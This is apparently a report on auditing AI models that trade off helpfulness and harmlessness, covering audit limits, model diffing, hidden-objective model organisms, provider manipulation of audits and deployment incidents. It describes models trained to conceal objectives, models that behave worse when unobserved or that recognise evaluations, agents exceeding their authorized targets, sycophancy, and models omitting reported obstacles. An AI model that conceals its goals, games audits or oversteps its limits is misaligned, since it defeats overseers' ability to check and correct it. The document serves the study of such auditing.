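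The harmlessness endpoint would be the most informative setting to test. If the cue triggers bad behavior there in the conditioned model but not in the harmlessness-only fixed model, sharing parameters has spread the behavior to a setting that would otherwise be free of it. If neither model misbehaves there, but the conditioned model and the fixed models both misbehave at weights of 0.2 and above, the conditioned model hides no more than the fixed set does at the weights they share. The conditioned model could also misbehave less than the fixed models, because it learned to tie the behavior to the helpfulness weight rather than to stray features of the prompt.

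The comparison would need many training runs of each kind. With 800 answers, a measured rate of 22% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is small compared with the difference between runs when a cue has no effect on one and works 90% of the time on another. In a study with one conditioned model and one fixed set, variation between runs could easily look like a difference between the two arrangements.

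## What an auditor can find with queries, weights and the control itself

Until researchers run such a comparison, auditors must rely on whatever access the provider gives them to find hidden faults, and that can be very little. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. More access would help auditors find some faults much more than others, and what they could learn from it depends on whether the provider runs a conditioned model or a fixed set.

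### When the model may change after the audit

The earlier calculations assumed that customers get the model the auditor tested. *Manipulation-proof auditing* drops this assumption. Godinot and colleagues describe it as a game between an auditor and a platform. The platform announces the class of models it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth. The auditor sends queries, which can depend on earlier answers, and records the replies. The platform may then switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answer to every recorded query. The auditor could catch a switch that changed any of those answers by sending the queries again.

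To win this game, the auditor needs an accurate measurement, and all the models that fit the recorded answers must have nearly the same value of whatever the auditor is measuring. Godinot and colleagues call the largest difference in that value between any two of these models the *diameter*. They measure the difference between the rates at which a yes/no classifier outputs yes for two groups of people. This measure runs from −1 to 1, so the diameter is at most 2.

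Suppose the class contains every possible yes/no function on a finite set of inputs, and the auditor has queried a share s₁ of one group and s₀ of the other. The theorem says that the diameter is then

2 − (s₁ + s₀).

The recorded answers do not constrain the model's answers on the remaining inputs. One model that fits them outputs yes for every unqueried member of the first group and no for every unqueried member of the second, and another does the reverse. If the auditor has queried a tenth of each group, the measure can therefore still vary by 1.8. This range depends on the fraction of each group the auditor queried, but not on which members were queried or what the answers were. No strategy for choosing queries can therefore narrow the range more than a random draw that takes as many members from each group as the strategy does.

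The same argument applies to harm. If the auditor has tested a share s of all possible prompts, a new model could repeat the tested answers and answer the rest harmlessly or harmfully, so its harm rate can vary by 1 − s. The 2,995 harmless answers that rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 in the tested model therefore give the auditor almost no information about the harm rate of another model that repeats them.

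Real models can't represent every function, so Godinot and colleagues extend the result to classes of models that can fit any answers on a limited audit set and still be accurate almost everywhere else, as large models often can. Such a class contains two models that repeat every recorded answer but favor different groups nearly everywhere else. This construction is more convincing than the formal bound, which is zero or negative when the auditor samples the same share of each group.

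The experiments used three small datasets and no language models. Platforms had more room to change their models when the model class could fit arbitrary labels more easily. The most accurate classes were mostly easy to audit, so honest platforms posed little problem. But a platform that wanted to evade an audit could choose the class that was hardest to audit and, in ten of twelve combinations of model type and dataset, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

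### Adding the setting to the input

The theorem applies unchanged to a conditioned model, because the prompt and setting together are simply a longer input, but there are more inputs to test. Suppose the chemistry assistant could receive only 10,000 different prompts, and the auditor has 6,000 queries. With six fixed models, the auditor can test a tenth of the prompts on each, and each model's harm rate could still change by 0.90. With a conditioned model at 101 settings, the auditor can test about 59 prompts per setting, and the harm rate at each setting could still change by 0.994.

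The conditioned model does worse, but neither figure is a useful guarantee. Real users can write far more than 10,000 prompts, and both figures are then almost exactly 1. This problem is already nearly as bad as it can be for large fixed models, so adding a control can't make it much worse.

The arrangements differ more in how much work a switch takes. To exploit the theorem, the provider of a fixed model has to train a new one that repeats the recorded answers. The provider of a conditioned model can change the setting without any training, but the model will then probably answer some recorded prompts differently, which an auditor could detect by repeating the queries. In either arrangement, the provider would have to deliberately train a model to misbehave only on prompts outside the record.

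Shared parameters might help the auditor. The theorem also covers an auditor who knows nothing about the model class, and Godinot and colleagues conclude that knowing the class is necessary, but not sufficient, for beating random sampling. If an auditor knows that every setting mixes the same two adapters, the recorded answers at 0.3 and 0.4 limit what the provider can do at 0.37. But the limit may be weak, because the provider can adjust billions of parameters. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops a more general idea, the auditor's prior, which is the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect for a given task. Answers that no model in this set would give are a sign of manipulation.

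*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) finds that queries can't feasibly expose hidden triggers when many policies earn nearly the same reward and differ only in rare situations. The paper proposes training the system to stay close to a trusted reference. This would suit a fixed model or a conditioned one, but a conditioned model would probably need a reference for each setting.

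### Faults that queries find easily

These limits apply to rare faults and to providers who may change the model. Queries work much better when a fault is broad and nobody is hiding it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or dependency after a stroke and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in predicted risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audited every model three times. It used only their predictions and was not told that any had planted flaws.

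It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs on the flawed copies. A simple script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The task was fairly easy, since the models had only 25 inputs and the mistreated subgroups contained 6–13% of patients. Access to the parameters made little difference. On the two clean neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's descriptions explained 95.1% of the variation in the model's output with the parameters and 94.7% without them.

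An auditor can vary the helpfulness weight as they would vary blood pressure in a risk model, so reckless advice at weights between 0.3 and 0.4 would look much like a jump in that model's predictions. But auditors can also get false leads, since 60% of GPT-6 Astra's 1,089 checkable reports of problems failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all checkable reports described problems that weren't in the model.

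Choosing queries cleverly can also help when the provider doesn't switch models. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for estimating unfairness in language models with fewer queries. The method works best when the auditor has a similar model as a stand-in. This is consistent with the theorem, because the method estimates how the current model behaves and doesn't guarantee anything about a later one.

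### What the parameters reveal

Access to a model's weights means access to its parameters, not to the preference weights. In a 2025 auditing game, four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that could only send queries did not. The successful teams also had the training data, so their success can't be attributed to parameter access alone.

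The hidden objective was to please reward models by exploiting 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to conceal the objective. Automated questioning almost never got it to confess, even when the questioner knew the objective. But the researchers found a feature inside the network that became active when the model exploited the biases. They didn't run another auditing game, so we don't know whether this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

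Comparing the rebuilt model with its base gave clearer clues. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both models on ordinary text, recorded the next words that the rebuilt model favored most relative to its base, and counted how often each word appeared. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" ranked near the top, and the full list pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. However, Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases, and an auditor who didn't might not guess what "chocolate" meant. The method needs only the scores for each next word, so a provider could allow it without sharing the parameters.

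A fixed set is well suited to such comparisons. Comparing the models trained at helpfulness weights of 0.2 and 0.4 mostly isolates what the extra weight changed. Comparing each model with the base shows what training changed overall. Ordinary outputs can also reveal a lot. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented differences, including a rise in the use of tables from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

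Comparisons of internals can mislead, because training may change how a model represents a concept without changing how the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that current methods can wrongly flag such a change as a new feature. Finding a confession-related feature in only one model also doesn't prove that the model uses it. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found no spurious differences when it tested its comparison method on two identical copies of a model.

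With a conditioned model, the auditor can run the same prompt at two settings and compare the activations. If the setting is written in the prompt, both runs use the same parameters, so the activations can't differ because separate training runs represented a concept differently. The auditor can also compare any two settings, even ones as close as 0.30 and 0.31, to look for a sudden change. If the setting mixes adapters, the auditor can examine each adapter separately, much as they would compare the models in a fixed set. These are reasons to expect the comparison to work, but they aren't test results on preference-conditioned models. A fixed set may also include a model trained without the suspect data, and a conditioned model has no such counterpart.

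### Finding a behavior without its cue

Access to a model's parameters also lets an auditor train it further. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model that already has a behavior should need less training to show it everywhere. They trained a small share of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behavior and measured how strongly the behavior appeared. They compared the result with a control model's, or with the same model's response to training on unrelated behaviors.

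The test models omitted warnings, flattered users or did other undesirable things only when told in their instructions that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't distinguish these models from clean controls. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished them for all five behaviors, although laziness showed up more clearly at 10–50%. Training all the parameters works less well because clean models then learn the behavior too.

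The method also worked on behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely says it has run code, but only in response to unusual prompts. Training 5% of the adapter parameters on examples brought out 64% as much of this behavior as training all the parameters. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had never found in the model.

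Kane and colleagues' method could help an auditor find conditional misbehavior in both arrangements, because the auditor has to guess the behavior but not the cue. In a fixed set, the models could serve as controls for one another. With a conditioned model, the auditor could compare it with an outside model or train it on several behaviors while holding the setting fixed. Kane and colleagues did not test a preference control or compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

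### How often auditors succeed

*AuditBench* gives the broadest set of success rates. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

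| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated prompts, continued as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts, continued as the user | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts, with forced openings to the answers | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed only queries, provided the interface allowed these unusual formats. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with some models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. On models with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat. In one case, a tool pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator still didn't guess that the model was cheating on programming tests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is weak by current standards, so a stronger one might make better use of such clues.

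How the researchers trained the model mattered about as much as the tool. Average success was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting behaviors can damage a model's general abilities, and that one common way of reading a model's internals works better on less damaged models. An experiment comparing conditioned and fixed models would have to check for this damage, because a difference in damage could be mistaken for a difference in how well each arrangement hides faults.

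A high success rate also means little if the auditor often reports hidden behavior in clean models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave a blind auditor answers from an unmodified Llama-70B. The auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden quirk only 49% of the time with one prompt and 53% with another. If errors were independent, an auditor with a 50% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag at least one of six clean models 98% of the time. Auditing a conditioned model separately at many settings would have the same problem.

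A model's internals are more useful to an auditor who knows what to look for. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognize lies by four language models. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a lie above an honest answer, so guessing would score about 50%. With 100 examples and one layer of the model's activations, the detectors averaged 92%, slightly better than the 90% they reached with 3,000 examples and no activations. But even with full access and the most data, detectors that scored 99% on familiar kinds of lie scored only 67% on kinds they hadn't seen in training. A detector trained at one preference setting may therefore need retesting at the others.

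### When sweeping the control helps

Anyone who can move a conditioned model's control can ask the same question at every setting and easily see what changes. The closest evidence on whether such sweeps find hidden problems comes from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They used activation steering to look for racial and gender bias, applying each vector at eleven strengths from −1 to 1. They fitted a straight line to the results and measured bias by its slope.

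The sweep found bias that ordinary tests missed. Changing an applicant's stated gender in a credit application changed Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit by less than one percentage point, but the sweep gave a slope of about five. In another task, the models decided whether to convict a defendant based on an irrelevant remark. The table shows four measures of racial bias, where positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

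| Model | Dialect changed in the text | Race stated in the text | Sweep, vector from dialects | Sweep, vector from racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The two sweeps agree on direction for every model, while the two text tests disagree for Saul-7B. But both sweeps point in the opposite direction from the test that states the defendant's race. Cyberey and colleagues argue that the sweep is closer to the real risk, and they found that text tests gave results closer to the sweep's when the text contained strong indirect signs of gender. Still, a court that states each defendant's race would probably see the bias in the third column. The sweep shows that the model's decisions depend on race, but an auditor still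 needs a test on realistic text to show whom the bias harms.

An auditor who looks only at the slope can also miss a fault. In the earlier three-output example, the false advice appears only at middle weights, so the best straight line through the results has a slope of zero. The auditor should look at the result for each setting as well as the trend.

Sweeps can also create false leads. *AuditBench* found that models steered toward honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which sent the investigator after the wrong behavior. Setting the chemistry assistant's harmlessness weight to zero could mislead an auditor in a similar way, because an assistant that explains how to make a toxic gas at zero may not do so at 0.8. The auditor might learn more from how far the control must move before the bad behavior appears, much like the amount of training in Kane and colleagues' method,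 but that idea needs testing.

### Faults that siblings share

Models trained from the same base can inherit the same faults. *AuditBench* says it did not remove the base model's existing quirks, so an investigator may find problems that nobody planted. A shared reward model can also spread faults, as with the refusals to answer a question about yogurt. This evidence doesn't show how often related models share faults, which matters a lot for the comparison.

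If each of six models has a 10% chance of a serious fault and the faults are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one model is faulty. If either all six have the same fault or none does, the chance is only 10%, but a fault would affect every customer. A conditioned model is closer to the second case because all its settings use the same parameters.

Ordinary testing finds a fault more easily when several models share it. If all six models give a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000, sending 500 prompts to each has a 95% chance of exposing the fault. If only one model has the fault, the chance is 39%. An auditor can't assume in advance that faults are shared, so each model still needs its own tests before approval.

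Comparing sibling models tends to hide shared faults, because whatever the two models have in common cancels out. Comparing two settings of a conditioned model has the same weakness. Comparing a sibling with the base model exposes faults that training added to every sibling, but not those the base already had. To find inherited faults, the auditor needs to compare with an unrelated model. Kane and colleagues used this approach to examine Gemma 3's tendency to express distress after several turns of conversation. In Gemma, training 15–25% of the adapter parameters brought out the behavior about as strongly as training all of them, but this was not the case in the unrelated models Qwen and OLMo.

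### Checking which model and setting are in use

Even a thorough audit protects customers only if the provider serves the audited model at the audited setting. The simplest check is to repeat recorded queries, but language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to compare how often certain kinds of answer occur. For example, only about 60 answers from each of the two versions of Gemini would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting their difference in table use, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

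Neighboring settings are much harder to tell apart. If the chemistry assistant refuses 30% of test prompts at one setting and 20% at another, the same check takes about 290 answers from each setting. If the rates are 30% and 29%, it takes about 32,600. A fixed set with widely spaced weights is easier to check because another model swapped in from the set will usually behave very differently. A small change in a conditioned model's setting may go unnoticed, but it will often matter less, unless it is near a point where behavior changes suddenly.

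A provider could also answer audit queries differently from ordinary ones. Goyal and colleagues studied a simple version, in which a developer returns a model's real answer to a different input. For a conditioned model, answering at 0.6 when the auditor asked for 0.2 is the same kind of substitution, because the setting is part of the input. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on about 1,050 small yes/no classifiers and tested them on other classifiers. Detectors that saw only the answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Adding the raw score behind each answer and the activations of three internal layers raised average success to about 69%.

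A full reply from a language model contains much more information than a yes or no, so auditors of chat systems may learn more from outputs alone than auditors who get only yes-or-no answers. But the result shows that extra queries can't always replace internal access, because they reduce random error without showing whether a plausible answer came from the right input.

A provider would find it harder to answer selectively if it couldn't tell which queries belonged to the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that changing a few answers can be enough to hide unfairness, and proposes a protocol that prevents a provider from tailoring its changes to the audit set. Godinot and colleagues recommend giving regulators more than query access, or requiring providers to supply certificates that are easy to check. A certificate has to identify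 the parameters that produced an answer and, for a conditioned model, the setting as well, including any setting that the provider's software chose automatically.

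## When the tested configuration is not the deployed one

A company that sells a chatbot usually adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's text, and often web search, filters, monitoring and a choice of personality or effort level. The model and these additions make up a *configuration*. Most of the controls in today's products are prompts and options around a model whose balance of objectives the developer fixed in training, and few are trained preference weights. Products therefore reveal little about how a conditioned model behaves between its trained weightings, but they are good evidence of how a test can miss what customers use.

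### Chatbots' answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. They took most questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

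An error rate like this depends on the configuration as well as the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes what surrounds the model on Claude.ai, the company's web app. The system prompt tells Claude to be politically neutral, a banner directs voters to a nonpartisan information service, and web search can bring in recent facts. Web search might correct a wrong registration deadline, though the neutrality instruction won't. The banner doesn't change a wrong answer but puts a reliable source next to it, so a tester who scores only the text will count an error that some voters would have avoided.

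Anthropic had tested the search feature in April with over 600 prompts about the midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 started a search on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right, so they don't contradict an error rate of one in three.

A tester could measure how much these additions matter by asking the same questions on Claude.ai and through the developer interface, which companies use to build the model into their own software. The tester would need about 470 answers from each to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of one in three from one in four. With 50 from each, the tester would usually miss the difference.

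Not every test covers both the developer interface and the web chatbot. *AI doesn't have all the answers*, a 2024 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, describes an earlier test in which about 50 experts questioned five models through developer interfaces. The test's organizers, who wrote the piece, acknowledge that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but point out that other AI services are built on them. That seems a fair defense. Results from a developer interface apply to the products that other companies build on it, whose users never see Claude.ai's banner, but it would be a mistake to read them as results about Claude.ai.

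The configuration also includes the user. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on an MIT team that studies such differences and thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

The mix of questions can change even if the configuration stays the same. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of 250,000 conversations from one week were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share among US users on Election Day was more than 5%. A fault that affected a third of those conversations would have affected about 0.17% of all conversations in the earlier week and at least 1.7% on Election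 Day. An average rate from early autumn would have made the fault look about ten times rarer than it was on Election Day.

### One model under different instructions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a cleaner example because OpenAI itself reported that instructions change the result. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that on two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It also reported that instructions OpenAI added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

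GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has at least two omission rates, one with the Codex instructions and one without. A company that builds its own coding agent on the same model but doesn't copy the instructions should expect the higher rate. An auditor who tested only Codex would underestimate that company's rate, and one who tested only the model without the instructions would overestimate Codex's.

If OpenAI had corrected the fault by retraining, every product using the retrained model would have included the correction. A correction in the prompt applies to only one product and lasts only while it stays in the prompt. Developers often use both methods. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt to avoid unsolicited political opinions and also trained Claude not to sway users on contested questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 94% for even-handedness in Anthropic's evaluation.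 A customer who uses the model without that prompt would need to know how much of the score depends on it.

Running one model with and without a system prompt shows what the prompt changes, but published comparisons don't always do this. In an earlier account of its election work, Anthropic showed Claude answers from before and after some system prompt changes. According to the captions, the first answer came from Claude Opus and the second from a new version of Sonnet 3.5, so a reader can't tell whether the prompt or the model made the difference.

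### What system cards cover

A *system card* is a developer's public account of the tests it ran on a model. OpenAI organizes its recent cards mainly by type of harm, though some sections cover a particular user group or product. For example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on safe answers for users under 18 and another on forecasting misbehavior by simulating the use of Codex inside the company. No heading in its chapters on safety, health, alignment and monitoring mentions an effort level or a personality option. This is weak evidence of a gap, because results for different effort levels could appear under any of those headings.

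The Codex simulation is one of the better attempts to make a test resemble real use. OpenAI reported that it drew on more than 54,000 internal tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier Sol model. Real tasks are less likely than invented ones to leave out what people ask for, but OpenAI's staff probably ask for different things than a school or a cleaning firm would.

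A model's effort level changes how much computing it spends on a request. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked GPT-6.2 Astra at three effort levels to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high", 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max". This was not a safety test, but the nearly eightfold difference in cost is a reason to doubt that one set of safety results describes all three levels.

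OpenAI tested the Pro setting of GPT-5.5, an older model, separately only "in certain cases", according to a summary on the website 4o4-ai that quotes the system card. Those were cases where the setting's extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This avoids a good deal of testing, but the developer has to guess correctly where the setting matters, and side effects tend to appear in unexpected places.

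Developers do test with safeguards both on and off. Anthropic did this when checking whether its models could run a political influence campaign without human help. With safeguards and safety training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. Ordinary users can get only what the models do in the first test, but someone could get what they do in the second if the safeguards failed. A buyer who read only one of the results would misjudge the product.

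After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. So the 48% doesn't measure how often the service customers used would have done this. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use the model with tools.

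A test can also differ from deployment because the model recognizes it as a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. If a model behaves better when it notices an evaluation, the evaluation itself acts as a cue, and even copying the deployed settings exactly won't make the test match deployment.

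Sometimes the tested configuration differs from the deployed one only because it was tested earlier. Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained that the model went into unproductive loops and marked tasks as finished too soon. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI believes some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements to the models.

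### Variants for approved users

Some customers get a model that will do more than the public one. OpenAI, for example, offers life scientists a variant called GPT-Rosalind-6, which it tested separately. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the variant's training data and its performance on virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols and predicting how coronaviruses enter cells. It also covers cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and the rules for deciding who gets access. An auditor would want a developer to report separate results like these for each model in a fixed set.

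OpenAI published a single system card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models that differ in cost and speed. The company treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and adapted the safeguards to each model. Sharing a card does no harm as long as it reports each model's results separately.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. The program changes the safeguards but not the models, so it looks more like one model with two settings. An auditor who measures the refusal rate on a public account learns little about the rate on an approved one, and a reader couldn't tell from the model name in a report which type of account the auditor had used.

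OpenAI's cybersecurity controls have the same structure. At launch, the company limited GPT-6 Astra to defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked it from creating exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that trusted users in a program called Daybreak were to get broader access later. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, but that score must have come from a configuration without the block. It is the right score for judging what the model could do if misused, but it doesn't measure how reliably the block works for ordinary customers, which requires a test with the block in place.

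### A changed instruction and a retrained model

Late on July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated software upstream of its chatbot Grok on X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had accidentally ended up in the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. The update was active for 16 hours, according to an xAI statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI then removed the old code and published a new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

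xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That is true in the sense that nobody had changed the parameters, and a checksum on the model would have matched throughout. But those parameters did produce the posts, and a different model might have refused to go along with the same instruction. Tests of Grok under its previous prompt could all have been sound and still given no warning.

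In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, the parameters were new and the intentions were sound. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update that the company finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result much as a preference vector does. This update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

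Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal has 80% of the total weight and three new signals each add 10% of the original total. Adding one lowers the main signal's share to 73%, and adding all three lowers it to 62%. If training starts to favor flattering answers when that share falls below 70%, each change passes its own test but the combined model fails.

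OpenAI did test the combined model before launching it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it. The deployed model was the same one OpenAI had audited, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. Using a set of fixed-preference models wouldn't prevent that omission.

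OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the damage quickly, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. An instruction can reach every user faster than a new model can. That speed helped OpenAI here, though it had made an instruction dangerous for xAI. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since disclosed updates more thoroughly. When it updated two GPT-6 models in October 2026, it published a separate card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment.

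The two cases show that a new instruction can spoil an unchanged model and that retraining can spoil a model that passes its tests, but they don't show which happens more often. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the April update was one of them, one failure in five gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72% for the true failure rate. A comparison would also need the number of times xAI and other companies changed a system prompt without trouble, which could be very large because prompts are so easy to change.

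Incidents are also a biased sample of faults. Millions of people could see that Grok was praising Hitler, and ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within days. A chemistry assistant that gives bad ventilation advice at one setting, in a confident and friendly tone, could go unreported for months. OpenAI's remedy for the flattery may create more such settings. The company concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

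## How existing rules certify a range instead of a point

Truck engines, aircraft and some medical software also operate under more conditions than anyone can test, but regulators still approve them. A regulator has to decide what the maker must test, what it can infer from the results and what voids the approval. The closest precedent for a preference control is the US regulation of heavy-duty diesel engines, which began with one fixed test. After engines that passed the test polluted heavily on the road, regulators added limits over a continuous range.

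### What engines did outside the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to rely on a laboratory test that ran an engine through a set sequence of speeds and loads and required its average emissions to stay below a limit. A ban on *defeat devices*, which weaken an engine's emission controls in ordinary driving, was supposed to limit emissions outside the test. When EPA proposed new limits in the Federal Register (1999), it noted that the ban had no numerical limit or test procedure. By then, engine computers could also save fuel in real driving by letting emissions rise.

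According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2000), the government had settled with seven of the largest manufacturers over engines that it believed broke the standards and the ban. It estimated that more than a million such engines, built since 1988, would emit over 15 million excess tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes. The excess in 1998 alone was 1.3 million tons, about 5% of the national total.

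These engines had much the same fault as a language model that misbehaves only under certain conditions. They ran cleanly under test conditions but not under others, so repeating the test would not have exposed the fault.

### Limits between the test points

EPA kept the old test and added requirements that took effect with model year 2007. The table uses the 2004 combined limit for nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, which is 2.5 grams per horsepower-hour of work.

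| Requirement | Operation it covers | Limit, in grams |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | A fixed sequence of speeds and loads | 2.5 on average |
| Steady-state test | Idle and 12 fixed combinations of speed and load | 2.5 on weighted average |
| Interpolated limits | Steady running anywhere between the 12 points | Set by the nearest four points |
| Not-to-exceed limit | Almost any driving in a wide control area | 3.125 over at least 30 seconds |

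The 12 points form a grid of three speeds and four loads. Suppose an engine emits 2.0, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.6 grams at four neighboring points. Linear interpolation gives 2.3 grams at the center of the rectangle between them. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *Exhaust Test Procedures for Heavy-duty Engines*, the manufacturer first scales up all the measured values, keeping their proportions, until their weighted average equals the legal limit, and then adds 10%. An engine already at the limit needs no scaling, so its maximum at the center is 2.53 grams.

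EPA made this surface a legal limit instead of assuming that engines would follow it. To make sure that emissions didn't peak between the fixed points, it also reserved the right to choose up to three more points, nicknamed "mystery points", for the manufacturer to measure. EPA notifies the manufacturer before the test, but the engine design is presumably finished by then. An auditor could do the same with a conditioned model by choosing extra preference weights after training ends.

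Testing three random points is a weak way to find excess pollution. If an engine pollutes too much over a tenth of the area, the test has only a 27% chance of catching it. The test probably works better at deterring manufacturers from tuning engines for the grid. The current regulation also narrowed the check to engines certified at 1.5 grams of nitrogen oxides or more, far above the 0.035 grams that applies from model year 2027.

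### The not-to-exceed limit

The not-to-exceed limit applies to much more of an engine's use but is looser, at 1.25 times the standard. EPA described it as a "no worse than this" requirement, and it applies both on the road and in the laboratory. Its control area covers most speeds and all loads above 30% of the engine's maximum torque, except where the engine produces less than 30% of its maximum power.

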